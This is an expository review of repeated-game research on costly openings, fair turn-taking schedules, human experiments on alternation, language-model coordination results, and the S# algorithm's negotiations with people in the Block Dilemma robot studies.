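This condition still allows essentially the same targets as the folk theorem, with security values calculated on the assumption that punishers don't randomise. This is because each player's best deviation depends only on what the other plays, so both can use their harshest actions against each other in the same round. Fleischmann and colleagues leave random actions, which are hard to verify, to future work. Without random actions, some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no stable sequence.

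In the example game, any target that gives both players more than 1 is achievable, including (2.4, 2.4), but the order of the schedule affects how many opening rounds of DD the players need. If each cycle begins with its three CC rounds, they need six. With only five, Row could cooperate twice and defect in the third CC round, for an average of 20/8 = 2.5, above the target of 2.4. If each cycle begins with its two CD rounds, three opening rounds of DD are enough, because Row receives nothing twice before its first chance to take 7.

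### Computing the cheapest opening

A program can easily find an opening that works, but finding the one in which players give up the least payoff is NP-hard. Suppose each player must give up at least 29 during the opening, and the available joint actions make both players give up 6, 10 or 15 per round. No combination adds up to 29, so the smallest possible loss is 30. With many possible losses and large numbers, no fast general method is known for deciding whether some combination adds up to an exact amount. Fleischmann and colleagues turn any such problem into a symmetric game, so a fast method for finding the opening with the smallest loss would also solve all of these problems quickly.

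The problem is only weakly NP-hard, which means that it is difficult only when the numbers are large. Fleischmann and colleagues give an algorithm for targets in which every scheduled joint action has the highest total payoff in the game. It begins with some opening that is known to work, whose total cost to both players is B, and looks for a cheaper one:

1. Start with an accumulated cost of 0 for each player.
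2. Try every joint action that neither player would want to deviate from at the current accumulated costs, and record the new pair of costs that each one leads to.
3. Discard any pair that the search has already reached, that is negative for either player, or that adds up to more than B.
4. Continue from each remaining pair. Of the pairs that are high enough to make the target schedule stable, choose the one with the lowest total.

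For a schedule of r rounds, the search covers at most about (rB)² pairs. The algorithm is therefore pseudo-polynomial, meaning that its running time depends on the size of the costs and not just on how many digits they have. If B is ten times larger, there can be a hundred times as many pairs to check. Berker and Conitzer had already found similar results for their symmetric version, which is weakly NP-hard and has a pseudo-polynomial algorithm. In that version, a program can order the actions in the opening by how much cost each one requires beforehand. This method fails when the same joint action tempts the two players by different amounts.

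Restricting the target to the highest total payoff ensures that no joint action can reduce the players' combined cost, so the search can safely abandon any opening that goes over B. With other targets, the lowest-cost opening might first accumulate a very large cost and then recover most of it through joint actions that pay more than the target.

This restriction excludes every useful target in the example game, because only DC has the highest total and Column would not accept DC forever. A program could still search for openings in a game this small, but the guarantee would not apply. Fleischmann and colleagues suggest handling other targets by limiting each player's accumulated cost, though this might miss the lowest-cost opening. They leave open the case of a fixed discount factor, because the cost a joint action requires would then depend on when the players use it.

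### Unequal costs in a symmetric game

The opening that sacrifices the least payoff may treat identical players differently. Fleischmann and colleagues show this with a symmetric game called Nose Goes, in which the players aim for mutual cooperation, worth 99 each. A lone defector gets 100 and its partner gets 0. The players also have two actions, H1 and H2, that are useful only in the opening. If Row plays H1 and Column plays H2, the payoffs are (5, 50), and if they swap actions, (50, 5). Every other combination gives both players 0.

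A player gains only 1 by defecting, so a single bad round is enough to deter it. If that round is H1H2, Row loses 94 and Column loses 49, a total of 143. The only single rounds in which both lose the same amount are those that pay them nothing, where each loses 99, a total of 198. Playing H1H2 and then H2H1 would also make their losses equal, but each player would lose 143.

Insisting on equality would therefore hurt both players. Even Row, who has the worse role, would lose 94 with the unequal opening instead of 99 with an equal one. The egalitarian rule, which protects the worse-off player, would select the unequal opening, but it would not determine who has to be Row.

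In a variant of the model, Fleischmann and colleagues assign roles at random whenever players meet a new partner. In Nose Goes, each player then has an expected opening cost of 71.5, although the costs within any one partnership are still unequal. Their hardness result and algorithm also apply to this variant. Players must complete at least one round before leaving, because otherwise a player who drew the worse role could leave immediately and try again for the better one.

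### Openings in populations

An efficient opening is useful only if the population adopts it. Russell and colleagues studied this in a symmetric prisoner's dilemma, using a model where sequences of actions spread when they earn more than average. Mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. If each player chooses actions for seven rounds and repeats the last one forever, there are 128 possible sequences. For very patient players, 17 of them are stable: permanent defection, and 16 that start with at least two defections and end in cooperation.

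In simulations from 100,000 random starting populations, the sequences that most often took over had longer openings than necessary. The best stable sequence cooperates as soon as it safely can, so any sequence that defects for longer can exploit it. Its chance of taking over fell as the number of possible sequences grew. A designer who computes the best stable sequence may therefore still have to persuade everyone to use it.

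Accidental breakups also make cooperation harder, because they send well-behaved pairs back to the beginning. Russell and colleagues show that with these payoffs, no cooperative sequence is stable if pairs break up by accident in at least half of the rounds.

Although players lose payoff in openings, being able to leave can increase cooperation overall. Graser and colleagues simulated populations of 100 players whose strategies could evolve freely, with and without the option to leave. Averaged over the range of payoffs and breakup rates they tested, cooperation was 42% higher with the option, though they caution that the figure depends on the range. Cooperators could leave defectors, so they spent more time with one another. Leaving also gave populations a way out of universal defection. Once players who defect and leave are common, a new strategy can succeed by defecting once, staying,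 and cooperating only if its partner has stayed too.

This strategy depends on tolerating a partner's defection in the first round. *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) found that learning agents can acquire that tolerance. The agents stayed unconditionally in their initial interactions and only later began to leave defectors.

On the internet, a player can escape its past by changing its name as well as its partner. Friedman and Resnick, in *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe a convention in which newcomers accept poor treatment from established players. They prove that no equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation than this convention does in a large population where players have finite lives, can change their identities and occasionally make mistakes.

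Some of the loss from leaving a partner can arise without any agreement to impose it. In *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows* (1996), some players are too short-sighted ever to cooperate. Partners start by testing each other and cooperate only if the test succeeds. The short-sighted players make cooperation possible among the rest, because the risk of meeting one gives the others a reason to keep their current partners.

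## Taking turns as a fair target

Some fair targets can be reached only as averages over several rounds. In the example game, DD is the only joint action that gives both players the same payoff, but it wastes most of what they could gain, so the egalitarian schedule has to combine CC and CD. The conflict between fairness and efficiency is sharper in games where every efficient outcome favours one player or the other, because the players can then achieve both only by taking turns.

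The standard example is the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to coordinate but each prefers a different outcome. *Normative conflict and history dependence in repeated coordination games* (Romero and Zhang, 2018) uses a version in which two colleagues have to pick one project, which fails unless both work on it. Each can insist on their favourite or give way.

| | Column insists | Column gives way |
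|---|---|---|
| **Row insists** | −1, −1 | 10, 0 |
| **Row gives way** | 0, 10 | −1, −1 |

The total payoff is highest when exactly one player insists, but that player gets all of it. If the players take turns insisting, each averages 5.

Alternating here doesn't depend on punishment. A player who insisted out of turn would get −1 instead of 0, and a player who gave way out of turn would get −1 instead of 10. Alternation is therefore an equilibrium even if both players know when the game will end, unlike cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The players' main difficulty is agreeing on a schedule.

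### Equal turns or equal payoffs

Now suppose Row's favourite project is worth 20 to Row instead of 10. Equal turns no longer give equal payoffs. If Row gets its way in a fraction t of the rounds, the payoffs are equal when 20t = 10(1 − t), or t = 1/3, so Row gets one turn for every two of Column's.

| Schedule | Row's average | Column's average | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row always gets its way | 20 | 0 | Utilitarian |
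| Equal turns | 10 | 5 | Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky |
| One turn for Row, two for Column | 6.67 | 6.67 | Egalitarian |

The security values are less than a tenth of a point below zero, so payoffs and gains are almost the same, and the rules select almost exactly these schedules.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules still select equal turns because they are scale-invariant. Under the egalitarian rule, Row has to share the improvement, so both players' average payoffs rise from 5 to 6.67. If Row's project were worth 50, Column would need five turns for every one of Row's to equalize their payoffs.

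### The order of the turns

A ratio doesn't determine who goes first. *Long-term Fairness with Bounded Worst-case Losses* (Balan, Richards and Luke, 2008), a George Mason University report, illustrates the problem with two professors who have to teach an easy class and a hard one between them every term. The easy class is worth 10 to whoever teaches it and the hard one is worth nothing, so a fair share is 5 per term. A professor's shortfall is how far their total so far is below 5 per term.

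If the professors alternate, the one who starts with the hard class is 5 behind after every odd term, and the other is never behind. If they follow the order 1, 2, 2, 1, where each number is the professor who gets the easy class, the largest shortfall is still 5, but they take turns being behind. The order 1, 1, 2, 2 is worse because the second professor falls 10 behind.

Order also affects discounted payoffs. With a discount factor of 0.9, alternating gives the professor who starts with the easy class 5.26 and the other 4.74, a gap of 0.53. Repeating the order 1, 2, 2, 1 reduces the gap to about 0.06. Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2012), in *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, study the Thue–Morse sequence, which reduces it to about 0.003. The sequence starts with 1, and each step adds a copy of everything so far with 1 and 2 swapped, which gives 1, 2; then 1, 2, 2, 1; then 1, 2,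 2, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2; and so on.

Kuzmics and colleagues prove that for any given cycle length, this sequence is more even than every cycle of that length if the players are patient enough. But it never settles into a repeating pattern, so no strategy with a fixed number of states can produce it.

When the players need unequal numbers of turns, a program can use one of Balan and colleagues' two approximation methods. In each round it picks the joint action with the smallest value of

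(k + 1)/f,

where k is the number of times the players have already used that joint action and f is its share of the target schedule. For the egalitarian target in the example game, f is 3/5 for CC and 2/5 for CD:

1. In round 1, CC scores 1.67 and CD scores 2.5, so the players use CC.
2. In round 2, CC scores 3.33 and CD still scores 2.5, so they use CD.
3. In round 3, CC scores 3.33 and CD scores 5, so they use CC.
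4. In round 4, both score 5. Using CC would leave Column 0.6 behind its fair share, while CD would leave Row 1.6 behind, so CC is the better choice.
5. In round 5, CC scores 6.67 and CD scores 5, so they use CD, and both are back at exactly their fair share.

Neither player is ever more than 0.8 behind, whereas Column would fall as much as 1.2 behind if all three CC rounds came first. Apart from starting at a different point in the cycle, this is the same spread-out schedule that needs less patience than the original order.

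The method limits the shortfall no matter how long the game lasts. In this example, no shortfall can exceed 1.6, however the program breaks ties. Finding the order with the smallest shortfall is NP-hard in general, but the proof lets the number of beneficiaries grow with the problem, so it doesn't show that the two-player case is hard. Balan and colleagues also assume a single decision maker who acts for everyone, so two self-interested players would first have to check that their target is enforceable.

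Because the method works with shares instead of a cycle, it can handle targets that no cycle reaches exactly. If the easy class is worth 1 to the first professor and √2 to the second, equal payoffs require the first to teach it in √2/(1 + √2) of the terms, or about 58.6%. That share isn't a ratio of whole numbers, so no repeating schedule gives the professors exactly equal payoffs.

### Games that end early

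The fairest choice also depends on how many rounds are left. Suppose the professors can teach both classes together, but this takes so much more work that it is worth only 1 to each. If they have just one term, teaching together is best for whichever professor would otherwise get nothing. With two terms, taking turns gives each 10.

With three terms, each can take one turn and they can share the remaining term, for a total of 11 each. If they alternated in all three, one would get 20 and the other 10. The egalitarian rule therefore selects sharing, even though it reduces their combined total from 30 to 22.

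A program that makes each round as fair as possible, without looking ahead, would choose sharing in the first term, because any other choice leaves one professor further behind. It would choose sharing in every later term for the same reason, so both professors would average 1 instead of 5. Tossing a coin each term gives both the right expected average, but after two terms there is a 50% chance that one of them has taught the easy class twice, and later tosses don't make up for it.

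If nobody knows when the game will end, the players can order their turns to limit how far either falls behind the fair average. In the Battle of the Sexes where Row's project is worth 50, that average is 8.33 each. If Row takes its single turn at the start of the six-round cycle, Column is never more than 8.33 behind. If Row goes last, Row falls 41.67 behind and stays there if the game stops just before its turn.

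### Agreeing on who starts

Two copies of the same program may have no way to tell which should go first, and they clash if both insist or both give way. *Achieving Intertemporal Efficiency and Symmetry through Intratemporal Asymmetry* (Lau and Mui, 2003) gives a strategy that solves this using randomness. Both players choose at random until one insists and the other gives way. From then on, each copies what the other did in the previous round, which makes them alternate. If they choose by tossing fair coins, the random phase takes two rounds on average.

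Players' choices at the start depend on what they expect to happen afterwards. Kuzmics and colleagues use a game with a discount factor of 0.9, in which the better role gives a payoff of 2, the other gives 1, and a clash gives nothing. If the players know that whoever first gets the better role will keep it forever, then in equilibrium each insists on that role about 91% of the time while they are still clashing, and the delay reduces each one's expected payoff to 0.99. If they know they will alternate, each insists only about 55% of the time and has an expected payoff of 1.36.

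Fairness is useful even to players who care only about their own payoffs, because it gives them less to fight over. Kuzmics and colleagues prove that the loss from an unequal arrangement doesn't disappear as the players become perfectly patient. Each round of delay hurts patient players less, but they wait longer for an agreement, which offsets the benefit.

### How often people alternate

Kuzmics and colleagues tested these ideas on Caltech students, who each played ten matches. In the two-player sessions, the roles paid 30 and 10, or 30 and 1, and a clash paid nothing. 81% of pairs began alternating as soon as they had first coordinated and made no mistakes for the rest of the match. One session displayed the running difference in payoffs to encourage something like the Thue–Morse order, but 74% of its pairs still alternated perfectly, preferring a simpler pattern to a slightly fairer one.

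Groups of three found taking turns much harder. When players could see one another's actions, 30% of groups rotated through the roles perfectly after first coordinating, compared with 3% when players saw only their own payoffs. Some groups with payoffs of 30, 20 and 10 used a simpler scheme in which two players alternated between the best and worst roles while the third kept the middle one, so all three averaged 20.

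Arifovic and Ledyard (2018), in *Learning to Alternate*, also ran their experiment at Caltech but found less alternation. Each pair played one 40-round match, and players chose a number from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 instead of choosing between two actions. In the symmetric game, the two good outcomes paid 15 to one player and 9 to the other. In the asymmetric game, they paid (20, 10) and (9, 17), so alternating gave averages of 14.5 and 13.5. In some pairs, players could see both players' payoffs, and in others, each player could see only their own.

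| Payoffs | Partner's payoffs | Alternated | Settled on one outcome | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Shown | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Symmetric | Hidden | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Asymmetric | Shown | 40% | 55% | 5% |
| Asymmetric | Hidden | 5% | 65% | 30% |

Each row covers about 20 pairs, so one pair accounts for roughly five percentage points. Arifovic and Ledyard classified pairs by their last four moves, so they counted some pairs that switched roles every few rounds as having settled on one outcome. Hiding payoffs still has a large effect in the asymmetric game. Among pairs that could see both players' payoffs, those that alternated started doing so after about eight rounds on average.

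Several differences between the two experiments could explain the gap. Arifovic and Ledyard deliberately recruited people with little experience of games where taking turns helps, and gave them only one match. The students in Kuzmics and colleagues' experiment could learn over ten matches and had more to lose from a bad role.

Cason, Lau and Mui (2011), in *Learning, Teaching, and Turn Taking in the Repeated Assignment Game*, directly measured the effect of experience on turn taking. They had 192 students at the University of Hong Kong play a game about two fishermen who choose between a good spot and a bad one. If both choose the same spot, they split its value. Each student played seven matches with different partners. After each round, a match had a 90% chance of continuing.

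The spots were worth 98 and 42 in the low-conflict version, and 120 and 20 in the high-conflict version. Alternating averages 70 in both, but in any single round a player does better by going to the good spot. A player due to take the bad spot could get 49 instead of 42 by doing this in the low-conflict version, and 60 instead of 20 in the high-conflict one. Alternation therefore needs a threat to sustain it, as it did in the game with restarts. If the players respond to any deviation by both going to the good spot forever, they need a discount factor of at least 1/7 in the low-conflict version and 2/3 in the high-conflict one.

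The chance of continuing was well above both thresholds, yet in matches of more than four rounds, 40% of pairs alternated in the low-conflict version and only 19% in the high-conflict one. Pairs that alternated took a median of three rounds to start and almost never stopped. The alternation rates were 20% and 7% when neither player had alternated with an earlier partner, and 100% in both versions when both had. Players who had already alternated were more willing to take the bad spot first and wait for their partner to understand.

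Experience wasn't assigned at random, so part of this difference may reflect the kind of person who tends to alternate. Still, the results suggest that an agent can often start turn-taking by giving way first, and that it loses little if its partner catches on quickly. A later section covers a robot that takes turns with people.

### When equal turns are not equal payoffs

Romero and Zhang had 144 students at the University of Arizona play five versions of the Battle of the Sexes, each with a new partner. Row's favourite outcome was worth 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50, while Column's was always worth 10. Half the students started with the symmetric game and moved towards the most unequal one, and the other half played the games in reverse order. Matches lasted between 67 and 142 rounds.

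In the unequal games, 23% of pairs settled on taking equal turns and 18% on equal payoffs. Only 5% always chose the outcome Row preferred, which would have produced the highest total payoff, and 5% always chose the one Column preferred. About half never settled on any of these patterns. Among students playing their first match, pairs in the most unequal game were roughly half as likely to agree on a fair schedule as pairs in the symmetric game.

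In one pair, this disagreement left both players worse off than either schedule would have. The row player, whose favourite outcome was worth 20, kept offering to alternate, while the column player held out for two turns to one, which would have equalized their payoffs. They clashed so often that each averaged 4.5. Equal payoffs would have given each of them 6.7, and equal turns would have given them 10 and 5. In other pairs too, row players tended to favour equal turns and column players equal payoffs.

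The order of the games also affected what students settled on. Those who started with the symmetric game settled on equal turns in 34% of their unequal matches and equal payoffs in 14%. Among those who started with the most unequal game, the figures were 12% and 22%. An agent that aims for equal payoffs may therefore have trouble reaching them if its partner has learned simple alternation in another game. But people can manage longer cycles, since almost a fifth of the pairs used one.

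### Learning programs and language models

A program that computes its target can generate the schedule directly, but a program that learns by trial and error has to discover it. Hanaki (2005) notes in *Individual and Social Learning* that people easily see the point of alternating, but standard learning models rarely reproduce this behavior. Arifovic and Ledyard also found that alternation was rare among simulated players that kept a collection of short plans, dropped those that would have scored poorly and made small random changes to the rest. When plans could be up to two rounds long, 5% of pairs learned to alternate within 40 rounds. Allowing plans of up to four rounds reduced this to 1%, because the players had more ways to fail to coordinate.

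Arifovic and Ledyard then gave some players alternation as their starting plan. In the symmetric game, 91% of pairs with one such player ended up alternating, but only 61% did when both players had the plan. Each of those players began with the turn that favored it, so the two clashed every round until random changes shifted one player's sequence. Two agents that agree on the ratio can still fail if they haven't settled who goes first.

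Language models have had similar trouble. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata et al., 2025) found that GPT-4 played well in games that reward self-interest but failed to match a partner that simply alternated in the Battle of the Sexes. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this is weak evidence about current models. *FAIRGAME* (2025) tested four later models in the same game. By the last round, pairs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o did so moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. But two agents that always choose one player's favourite also coordinate perfectly, so coordination alone doesn't show that the outcome is fair.

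Letting models talk to each other doesn't reliably help. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), Llama 4 agents playing in English or Arabic often did slightly better without communication, especially in single-round games.

Two papers from 2026 bear on alternation less directly. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* found that models from different developers and generations vary more in how they cooperate than in how they compete, so a designer can't assume that two models will follow the same convention. *Do Language Models Mix?* tested whether models can choose unpredictably, which identical agents need to do to settle who starts. In a version of matching pennies, Gemma 4 31B picked the first-listed option 78% of the time when it answered immediately, and Qwen3.8 27B did so 59% of the time.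 The letters labelling the options influenced Nemotron 3.5 Lightning's choices.

If Gemma's bias carried over to the Battle of the Sexes, two copies that saw the options in the same order would clash in about 66% of their opening rounds, compared with 50% for fair coins. They would need about three rounds on average to break the tie, instead of two. Listing the options in opposite orders for the two copies would make the bias help, because they would then choose differently 66% of the time.

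## S# and the Block Dilemma: a robot offers people an efficient but risky deal

Two copies of a program can alternate as soon as they settle who goes first, because both have computed the same schedule. A human partner has no such schedule and may not have noticed that alternating is worthwhile. The person may also prefer another arrangement, and may suspect that a partner who takes the first turn will take the second as well. An agent that works with people therefore needs several targets and a way to discover which ones its partner will accept.

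Crandall (2014) introduced an algorithm of this kind, called S++, in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) enabled it to exchange messages and named the result S#, pronounced "S sharp".

### A shortlist of targets

S++ is an expert algorithm. Before the game it computes a set of complete strategies, called experts, and during the game it selects which one to follow. In the 2018 version, ten of the thirteen experts aim for a computed target. S++ finds the targets with FolkEgal's planning method, using several weightings of the two payoffs, each of which gives an efficient plan. It also evaluates alternating between two plans, but excludes longer cycles because a partner would find them hard to recognise.

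S++ keeps five of these candidates as targets. One is the closest to the egalitarian point. Two are self-serving, one for each player, and give that player the highest payoff that leaves the other at least its security value. S++ chooses the last two to make the five as different as possible. It then creates two experts for each target, one that plays its part of the schedule whatever the partner does and one that also punishes.

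The punishing expert keeps a running account, much like the debit in Lerer and Peysakhovich's method. After a profitable deviation, it holds the partner's payoff down until the partner has received less in total than it would have under the schedule. Suppose the target in the example game is CC and Column plays D once, getting 3 instead of 2. After one round of punishment, Column has a total of 4, the same as if it had followed the schedule. After a second round, it has 5 instead of 6, and the players return to CC.

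Four of the candidates in the example game give both players at least their security values:

| Schedule | Row's average | Column's average |
|---|---|---|
| CC, DC | 5.5 | 1 |
| CC | 4 | 2 |
| CD, DC | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| CC, CD | 2 | 2.5 |

The egalitarian target of (2.4, 2.4) is missing from the candidates because its schedule takes five rounds. The closest candidate alternates between CC and CD. Alternating between CD and DC is inefficient because both players would do better with CC, so mixing two efficient plans doesn't always produce an efficient one.

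S++ chooses among its experts by means of an aspiration level, α, its current estimate of the average payoff it can achieve. Each expert has a potential, which is roughly what it would earn if the partner went along with it. S++ considers only the experts whose potential is at least α. After following one of them for m rounds and averaging R per round, it updates its aspiration:

α ← λᵐα + (1 − λᵐ)R,

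where λ is a number between 0 and 1, and a higher λ means slower change.

In Crandall's version, the aspiration α starts at the highest potential of any expert. If Row has only the four targets in the table, α starts at 5.5 and Row considers only the first target. If Column refuses and the two play DD, a λ of 0.9 brings Row's aspiration below 4 after four rounds, and CC becomes eligible. The alternation between CC and CD becomes eligible after 15 rounds. With a λ of 0.99, the value Crandall used, even CC would become eligible only after 41 rounds.

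The method therefore favours the targets that give the agent the highest payoffs. It doesn't value fairness for its own sake, and S++ tries a fair target only after greedier ones have failed. If the partner gives in to a greedy target, S++ has no need to try a fairer one. Two copies of S++ usually reach a fair arrangement anyway, because neither gives in. In Crandall and colleagues' simulations of Chicken, a game in which each player does best by standing firm while the other yields, two copies began by trying to bully each other and then switched to fair cooperation.

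The most self-serving targets are also hard to enforce. Under the CC, DC schedule, Column gets only its security value, so no finite punishment deters Column from deviating, and S++ would keep punishing until it switched experts. The 2014 version avoided this by requiring every target to give both players strictly more than their security values.

Starting high works well against other programs. Crandall and colleagues compared S++ with 24 other algorithms on 144 types of game with two players and two actions each. S++ ranked first or second on all six performance measures, whether games lasted 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds.

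However, Crandall had already found a weakness in the aspiration filter in earlier simulations. An opponent called Bully always plays for the arrangement that gives it the highest payoff, so the most profitable reply is often to accept a modest payoff. Over the first 100 rounds against Bully, one of the algorithms Crandall tested did better without the filter, because the filter excluded modest but realistic options. People who prefer a modest arrangement could cause the same problem.

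### Adding messages

Crandall and colleagues first tested S++ with people in four games of at least 50 rounds each. They counted a round as cooperative if both players followed the Nash bargaining solution, which happened in fewer than 30% of rounds. People did not consistently cooperate with one another in these games either, but copies of S++ did.

The researchers suspected that people needed to talk. S++ is well suited to this because each of its experts has a purpose that is easy to put into words, unlike the internal numbers of most learning programs. S# sends messages that state the expected schedule, threaten to punish deviations, praise a partner who complies, and complain about one who doesn't. It also announces when it is punishing and when it has forgiven. The messages come from a fixed list and depend on the expert S# is using at the time, so S# usually does what it has announced.

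S# also responds to its partner's proposals by narrowing its choice to experts that match the latest one and still meet its aspiration. If there are none, it chooses as S++ would. A partner could exploit this by repeatedly proposing cooperation and then defecting, so S# listens less to partners who break their proposals. It also stops talking to a partner who repeatedly ignores its suggestions.

In the final study, 66 volunteers played the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and a turn-taking game through a computer that hid who or what their partner was. Without messages, neither pairs of people nor people playing with S# cooperated often. Messages doubled the rate of cooperation for both kinds of pair. S# made more threats and hostile remarks than people did, and people gave more praise. Participants still rated the two about equally for intelligence and clarity, and many could not tell which they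 had played with.

Copies of S# did better still. Even without messages, they cooperated as often as people did with messages. Crandall and colleagues attribute the difference to two human habits. Many people abandoned cooperation after establishing it, and nearly always did worse as a result, and a sizeable share broke promises. The researchers estimate that pairs of people without these habits would have cooperated almost as much as pairs of S#, if nothing else about their play had changed.

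They also tried a game in which each round takes several moves. Two players share a set of blocks, and they can settle for 18 points each or take turns getting 40 and 10, for an average of 25 (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017, *Cooperating with Machines*, a preprint of the same research). An early version of S#, which could send messages but not respond to them, earned substantially more with human partners when it was allowed to talk.

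### A safe split or a better deal

In *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020) used this block game, which they called the Block Dilemma, to investigate why S# has trouble cooperating with people when it can't talk. They paid participants what they earned in the game.

Each round begins with nine blocks of various shapes and colours, each marked with a value in cents. The players take turns picking blocks until each has three. A set is valid if its blocks all have the same shape, all have the same colour, or have neither shape nor colour in common. A player with a valid set earns the total value of its blocks, and a player with an invalid set loses a quarter of the total value of its blocks.

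The three squares are worth $2.00 together and the three triangles $0.50. Pedersen and Crandall (2023), in *AlegAATr the Bandit*, a later study with the same game, list the payoffs of some typical outcomes:

| Outcome | Player 1, per round | Player 2, per round |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 always gets the squares | $2.00 | $0.50 |
| Players alternate between squares and triangles | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| Players split the blocks evenly | $0.90 | $0.90 |
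| Only player 1 completes a set | $0.90 | −$0.42 |
| Neither completes a set | −$0.36 | −$0.19 |

The even split, which Whiting and colleagues call "aloof cooperation", is fair within each round, so neither player has to trust the other to return a favour. Alternation pays 39% more, but the player who takes the triangles first earns $0.40 less than under the even split and depends on the partner to yield the squares next time. A player can punish a partner who doesn't yield by taking a block that the partner needs, although this usually leaves the punisher without a valid set too.

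### Pairs of people and pairs of programs

In the first of their four studies, Whiting and colleagues had 20 pairs of people play 15 rounds without knowing how many there would be. Ten pairs could talk freely. The other ten could not communicate, and blinders on the table kept them from seeing each other's faces.

None of the silent pairs alternated. Most settled on the even split, sometimes after a struggle. In one pair, player 1 came out ahead for three rounds before both accepted the even split for the remaining twelve. Many of the pairs who could talk alternated, four of them throughout. Pairs who could talk cooperated in significantly more rounds (p = 0.007) and earned an average of $1.08 per person per round, compared with $0.67 for silent pairs.

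Players used conversation for several purposes, and some pairs needed it to find the best arrangement. In one pair, player 2 suggested alternating between squares and triangles, but player 1 first argued for alternating between red and blue sets. Another pair used the red and blue plan for the whole match because player 2 agreed to it without checking the sums.

A third pair used talk to make a threat. They worked out that alternating between squares and triangles would give the best payoffs, but player 1 kept taking the squares for three more rounds, reasoning that picking first made it possible to bully player 2. Player 2 asked, in a friendly way, whether retaliation might work, then tried it in round 6, and neither player completed a set. That single round of punishment was enough to make player 1 give up the squares in round 7, and they alternated for the rest of the match. This is the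 kind of enforcement that the folk theorem describes.

For the second study, the researchers simulated 40 matches between copies of S# with messages and 40 without. Even without messages, the copies often ended up alternating. They almost never used the even split. They also bullied each other more than people did, especially without messages, and took longer to settle, so they earned less in the early rounds. In one match, the second copy dominated for two rounds, then the copies fought in the third and alternated for the remaining twelve.

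The aspiration level explains why the copies skipped the even split. In early rounds, S# aims either to get the squares every time or to alternate. Once two copies alternate, each averages $1.25, so nothing lowers their aspirations to $0.90. S# usually considers the even split only after the more profitable targets have failed. The exception is the first two rounds, when the even split can appear because this version of S# opens with its best reply to the partner.

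S# can take most of a short match to lower its aspiration enough to consider the even split. Suppose it starts with an aspiration of $2.00, averages $0.25 per round while the players fight, and has a λ of 0.9. It would consider alternation after six rounds and the even split after ten. A person who wanted the even split from the start might have given up on S# by then.

### People and the robot

In the third study, 45 people each played 15 rounds with Tibor, a Sawyer robot that used S# to choose blocks and a gripper to pick them up. The human always picked first. Tibor had a screen for a face and could speak. In some matches it announced its strategy and what it expected from the person. In some it showed emotions, blinked, followed the person's movements with its eyes and talked about its feelings. Whiting and colleagues tested each kind of signal alone, both together, and neither.

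People could speak to the robot in every condition, using a set list of phrases, and S# took account of their proposals even when it did not speak.

When Tibor gave no signals, it and its partner cooperated in about 25% of rounds, counting both alternation and the even split. Three of the twelve people in this condition alternated with it for at least two rounds in a row. The rate of cooperation was more than twice as high in each of the other three conditions. Announcing its strategy significantly increased both overall cooperation (p = 0.009) and alternation (p = 0.003). Emotional signals alone also increased overall cooperation (p = 0.007), but their effect on alternation was less certain (p = 0.061).

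The table shows average earnings per round for people in the first study and for people and the robot in the third.

| Pair | Each person | Robot | Total for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, talking freely | $1.08 | – | $2.16 |
| Two people, silent | $0.67 | – | $1.34 |
| Person and robot that announced its strategy | $0.76 | $1.04 | $1.80 |
| Person and robot that did not | $0.46 | $0.76 | $1.22 |

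When the robot announced its strategy, the pair earned $1.80 per round, the same total as the even split, but the person received $0.14 less than an equal share. Across all four conditions, the robot averaged $0.90 and the people $0.61, even though the people always picked first.

The proposals help explain the gap. In 12 of the 22 matches where Tibor could announce its strategy, it proposed that it should always get the squares, and it made this proposal 32 times in total. People proposed always getting the squares themselves in only 4 of the 22. S# made these proposals because taking the squares every round has the highest potential, so it tries that target before it has evidence that the partner will refuse.

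Across all the conditions, 36 of the 45 people proposed alternating or agreed to it at least once, but only 12 made it their first proposal. Among those who discussed it with a robot that gave signals of either kind, 23 of 28 eventually alternated, compared with 3 of 8 among those whose robot gave none.

Both the robot's strategy and people's choices contributed to the five failures in the silent condition. One person proposed alternation and tried to carry it out, but the robot kept trying to bully them. Two proposed it and then refused to let the robot have the squares when its turn came. Another took a mixed set in a round when the robot was prepared to give up the squares. The fifth proposed alternation only in the last round.

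### A hidden algorithm in a person's place

People may have cooperated less with the silent robot because they knew it was a robot. To check this, Whiting and colleagues ran a fourth study in which ten people played what looked like the silent game from the first study. The partner across the table was human but secretly picked whatever blocks S# chose.

The results resembled those with the silent robot. Participants and S# fought significantly more than silent pairs of people did (p = 0.014) and probably cooperated less (p = 0.087). Participants earned only about half as much as they would have with a human partner. S# earned about as much as a human partner did, because it so often got the better outcome.

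This is good evidence that S#'s strategy can cause the breakdown without any prejudice against machines, because the participants believed they were playing with a person. Prejudice may still have an effect, though. With ten people in one group and twelve in the other, even a sizeable difference between the hidden algorithm and the visible robot could have gone undetected. People could also speak to the robot but not to the human who was secretly following S#. A later section covers experiments that vary only what people believe about their partner.

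### Risk, greed or arithmetic

Whiting and colleagues conclude that S# looks only for efficient arrangements, while people also consider risk and fairness. Their evidence on fairness is reasonably strong. People rarely bullied each other, seldom asked for all the squares, and fought back when S# took them. However, S# bullies because taking the squares every round pays it more than alternating, not because it is more efficient. Both produce a total of $2.50.

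The studies therefore don't separate two explanations for the failures with people. S# may have offered a deal that was too risky, or it may have begun by demanding too much. A direct test would remove the target in which S# always gets the squares and leave everything else the same. If people then alternated with a silent S#, its initial demands would have been the main obstacle. If they still insisted on the even split, the risk of alternating would be a better explanation. The change would make S++ less successful against other programs, because some of its success comes from exploiting those that give in.

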